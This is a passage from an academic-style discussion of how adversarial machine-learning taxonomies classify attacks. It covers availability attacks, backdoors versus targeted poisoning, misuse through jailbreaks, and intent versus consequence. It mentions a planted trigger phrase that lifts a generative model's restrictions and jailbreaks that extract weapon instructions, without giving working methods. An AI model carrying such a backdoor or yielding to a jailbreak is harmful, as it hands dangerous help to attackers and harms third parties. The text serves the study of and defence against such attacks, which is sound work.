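Both results follow because these authors, like Jagielski and colleagues, classify violations by the breadth of the damage. The 2024 edition from NIST defined an availability attack as an "indiscriminate attack", which would rule out targeted availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues dropped "indiscriminate" from the definition, and for generative models they accept that an attacker may block just one capability. In their chapter on poisoning predictive models, they still pair availability with indiscriminate damage.

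### Whether backdoors and targeted poisoning need separate classes

Biggio and Roli grouped backdoors with other poisoning attacks that cause specific errors and leave normal operation intact. They explained both by the same mechanism. The attacker places mislabelled examples far from the rest of the training data, the model learns the wrong label for that region, and the attacker later exploits the error. On this view, "backdoor" is mostly a newer name for a kind of attack researchers already knew.

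Four years later, a survey by Cinà and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, separated the two, mainly because a backdoor normally requires control of later inputs as well as the training data.

The separation also helps defenders choose a defence. They can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger or filter out inputs that contain it, but targeted poisoning has no trigger to find. Vassilev and colleagues describe a large literature on backdoor defences but call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". They also note that many backdoor defences assume a fixed trigger and may fail when it varies between inputs.

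These are good reasons to distinguish two techniques, but they don't show that the attackers have different goals. The criterion of control also misclassifies Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor as targeted poisoning, because the users supply the trigger.

Making backdoors a separate class under integrity doesn't solve the problem either, because some violate availability or privacy instead. Vassilev and colleagues partly allow for this by listing backdoors under both integrity and privacy for generative models. They also describe a planted phrase that removes a model's restrictions whenever it appears in a prompt, which serves another goal.

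### Misuse as a fourth goal

That goal is misuse, which Vassilev and colleagues define as getting around technical restrictions that the owner of a generative model has placed on its use. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it would normally refuse to give, perhaps for making a weapon. The user receives the output they wanted, and the instructions may be correct and reveal nothing confidential about the model, its training data or its other users. The harm comes from what the user can now do to people who may never have used the chatbot. Because this harm doesn't fit under availability, integrity or privacy, Vassilev and colleagues gave it its own class. They don't divide the class by type of harm, because the same techniques often work for different kinds of misuse and on different models. The 2024 edition had called its additional class of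 attacks on generative models "abuse".

The older Berkeley definition of integrity can describe part of a jailbreak, since a harmful request that gets past a safety filter is a false negative. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system fail at its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. A jailbreak arguably meets that definition too, since refusing dangerous requests is one of the system's objectives. Jailbreaks differ more clearly in who is harmed, because Vassilev and colleagues associate integrity violations of generative models with attackers who exploit users' trust in a system, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

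### What the attacker wants and what happens

Tabassi and colleagues objected to classifying the effects of an attack by the attacker's intent. They made consequences a separate dimension because an attack's effects also depend on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted.

Two earlier cases support them. The effect of the correlated outlier attack on Polygraph depends on the operator's settings, and Zhang and colleagues tried to enable misuse through a backdoor but often produced only incoherent text.

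Tabassi and colleagues kept integrity, availability and confidentiality, but used them to name what happened to the system. Vassilev and colleagues returned to classifying attacks by goal, while acknowledging that one technique can serve several goals. Their index lists prompt injection under integrity, availability, privacy and misuse. It also lists supply chain attacks alongside these goals, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than a goal.

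The best reply to Tabassi and colleagues comes from the method of Biggio, Fumera and Roli. A designer testing a system before release has no consequences to observe, but can assume a goal, specify what the attacker knows and can change, and then work out the most damaging attack and measure its effect. The designer needs the goal because it determines what the attack optimises. In contrast, someone investigating an attack that has already happened can see the damage but may never find out what the attacker wanted.
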